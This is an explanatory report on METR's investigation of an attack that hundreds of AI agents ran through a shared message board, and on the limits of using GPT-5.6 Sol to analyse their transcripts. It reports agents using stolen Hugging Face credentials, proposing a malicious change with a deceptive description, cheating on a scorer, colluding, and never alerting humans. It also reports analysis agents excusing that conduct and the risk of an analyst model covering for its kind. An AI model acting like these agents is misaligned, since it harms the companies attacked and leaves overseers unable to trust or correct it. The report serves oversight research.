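Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He writes that the output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. A single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data, and agents seemed to struggle to get useful work from their sub-agents. Dividing the reading among agents therefore didn't ensure that any of them understood the data as a whole.

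The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the agents under study had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, replied that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

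This mistake is worse than leaving out a fact, because the second review made the account more misleading by treating approval from other attackers as permission. In the report carried by The Indian Express, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the agents' code words often confused it. For example, agents used "poisoned" to describe an agent that had already seen its answer by cheating and expected the scorer to fail it for that reason.

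METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but it still thinks a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

However, time was short, and METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible". Three people reading 12 hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 4.3 million tokens in six days, which is less than one transcript of 5 million tokens. They could have read a small random sample closely, but would probably not have pieced together projects that involved hundreds of agents.

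The investigators focused their own reading on the most important claims. Greenblatt writes that they tried to get the analysis agents to present each argument with its evidence so that a person could check it, though this could not reveal events the agents had missed.

The investigators also could no longer check details after they left the building. METR says it lost track of which agent had written one passage of reasoning. It also had to reconstruct a message from two fragments, and could not confirm whether the agent that received it went through with a risky experiment. An investigator with limited access should save the run number and position of every quotation before leaving.

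### A model that studies its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol was both METR's main analysis tool and one of the models under investigation. It accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in OpenAI's final selection, or about 10%. METR's other classifier, Terra, also came from OpenAI.

LLM judges often favour their own model family, and METR warns of a similar bias in Sol, whose choice of anecdotes may make the agents seem better intentioned, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. The findings about deception and organisation are therefore most exposed to this bias.

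Sol may have been credulous because it is related to the agents, or because any model that reads millions of tokens of other agents' reasoning might begin to accept their assumptions. METR didn't report a comparison with a model from another developer, so it's unclear how much each explanation contributed. A useful test would be to give the same few dozen transcripts to Sol, an unrelated model and a person, and compare what each labels as deceptive.

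An analyst model related to the agents' models might even find their messages easier to interpret. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models. But Wijk's remark about code words suggests that any such advantage was limited, and an analyst that finds an obscure message easy to interpret may just be more confident in a wrong reading.

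Deliberate deception is a more serious possibility. Copies of Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted, and METR thought that reading the transcripts might also make Sol more likely to think of colluding with other agents. METR noticed no lies from Sol, but isn't confident that it would have caught one.

Greenblatt says the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage, and the known failures look more like carelessness and gullibility. He doubts future investigators will be able to assume there is no sabotage. They could measure part of the risk by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and counting how often the model reports it, although a model that recognised the test might behave differently.

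### Findings that don't depend on the model's judgement

Some of METR's conclusions rely on Sol much more than others do. In several cases, the answer can be checked by a program, by a person or against a company's records.

| Finding | Check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents posted over 70,000 messages and files | Text patterns and successful decoding of files | Messages that fit no pattern |
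| The transcripts hold over 90% of the board's activity | People can compare each sampled message with the action that wrote it | Agents that read but never posted |
| The attack ended on 13 July | Hugging Face reports cutting off access that day | Little |
| Agents signed 429 messages | Digital signatures, which a program can verify | Signatures in an unusual format |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Reading of selected passages only | Errors in Sol's labels |
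| Nearly all joiners wanted information about the scorer or access to it | Reading of selected passages only | METR had no time to inspect the labels in detail |
| No agent tried to alert humans | None | Cases that Sol missed |

The digital signatures are a rare case of agents making the analysis easier. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to publish cryptographic keys and sign their messages. METR found 19 agents that had done so. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key wrote the message, whatever name appears on it, so no judge has to decide whether the writing styles match.

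Claims that something never happened are the hardest to support. Sol found ten possible cases of agents considering whether to alert humans, and METR thinks three to six of them were real. The agent did not go on to alert humans in any of these cases. If Sol missed half of such cases, an agent could have alerted humans in one of those it missed.

METR is more confident that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, because many of them wrote this down. The quotations prove that some agents knew, but it is less certain how many did, since METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts from the early set of 285 for this. It saw no agent that thought the hacking was an intended part of the task. Even in a random sample of 30, that result would be consistent with up to about 10% of agents thinking so, and OpenAI had selected the early set for signs of intrusion.

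METR's account can also be compared with OpenAI's technical report, which METR didn't see before publication. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The two accounts largely agree on the sequence of events, but part of this agreement was to be expected, because METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, and OpenAI drew on METR's work in its own analysis.

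They also differ on at least one detail. METR writes that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. The two organisations may have counted differently, but outsiders can't tell without the transcript.
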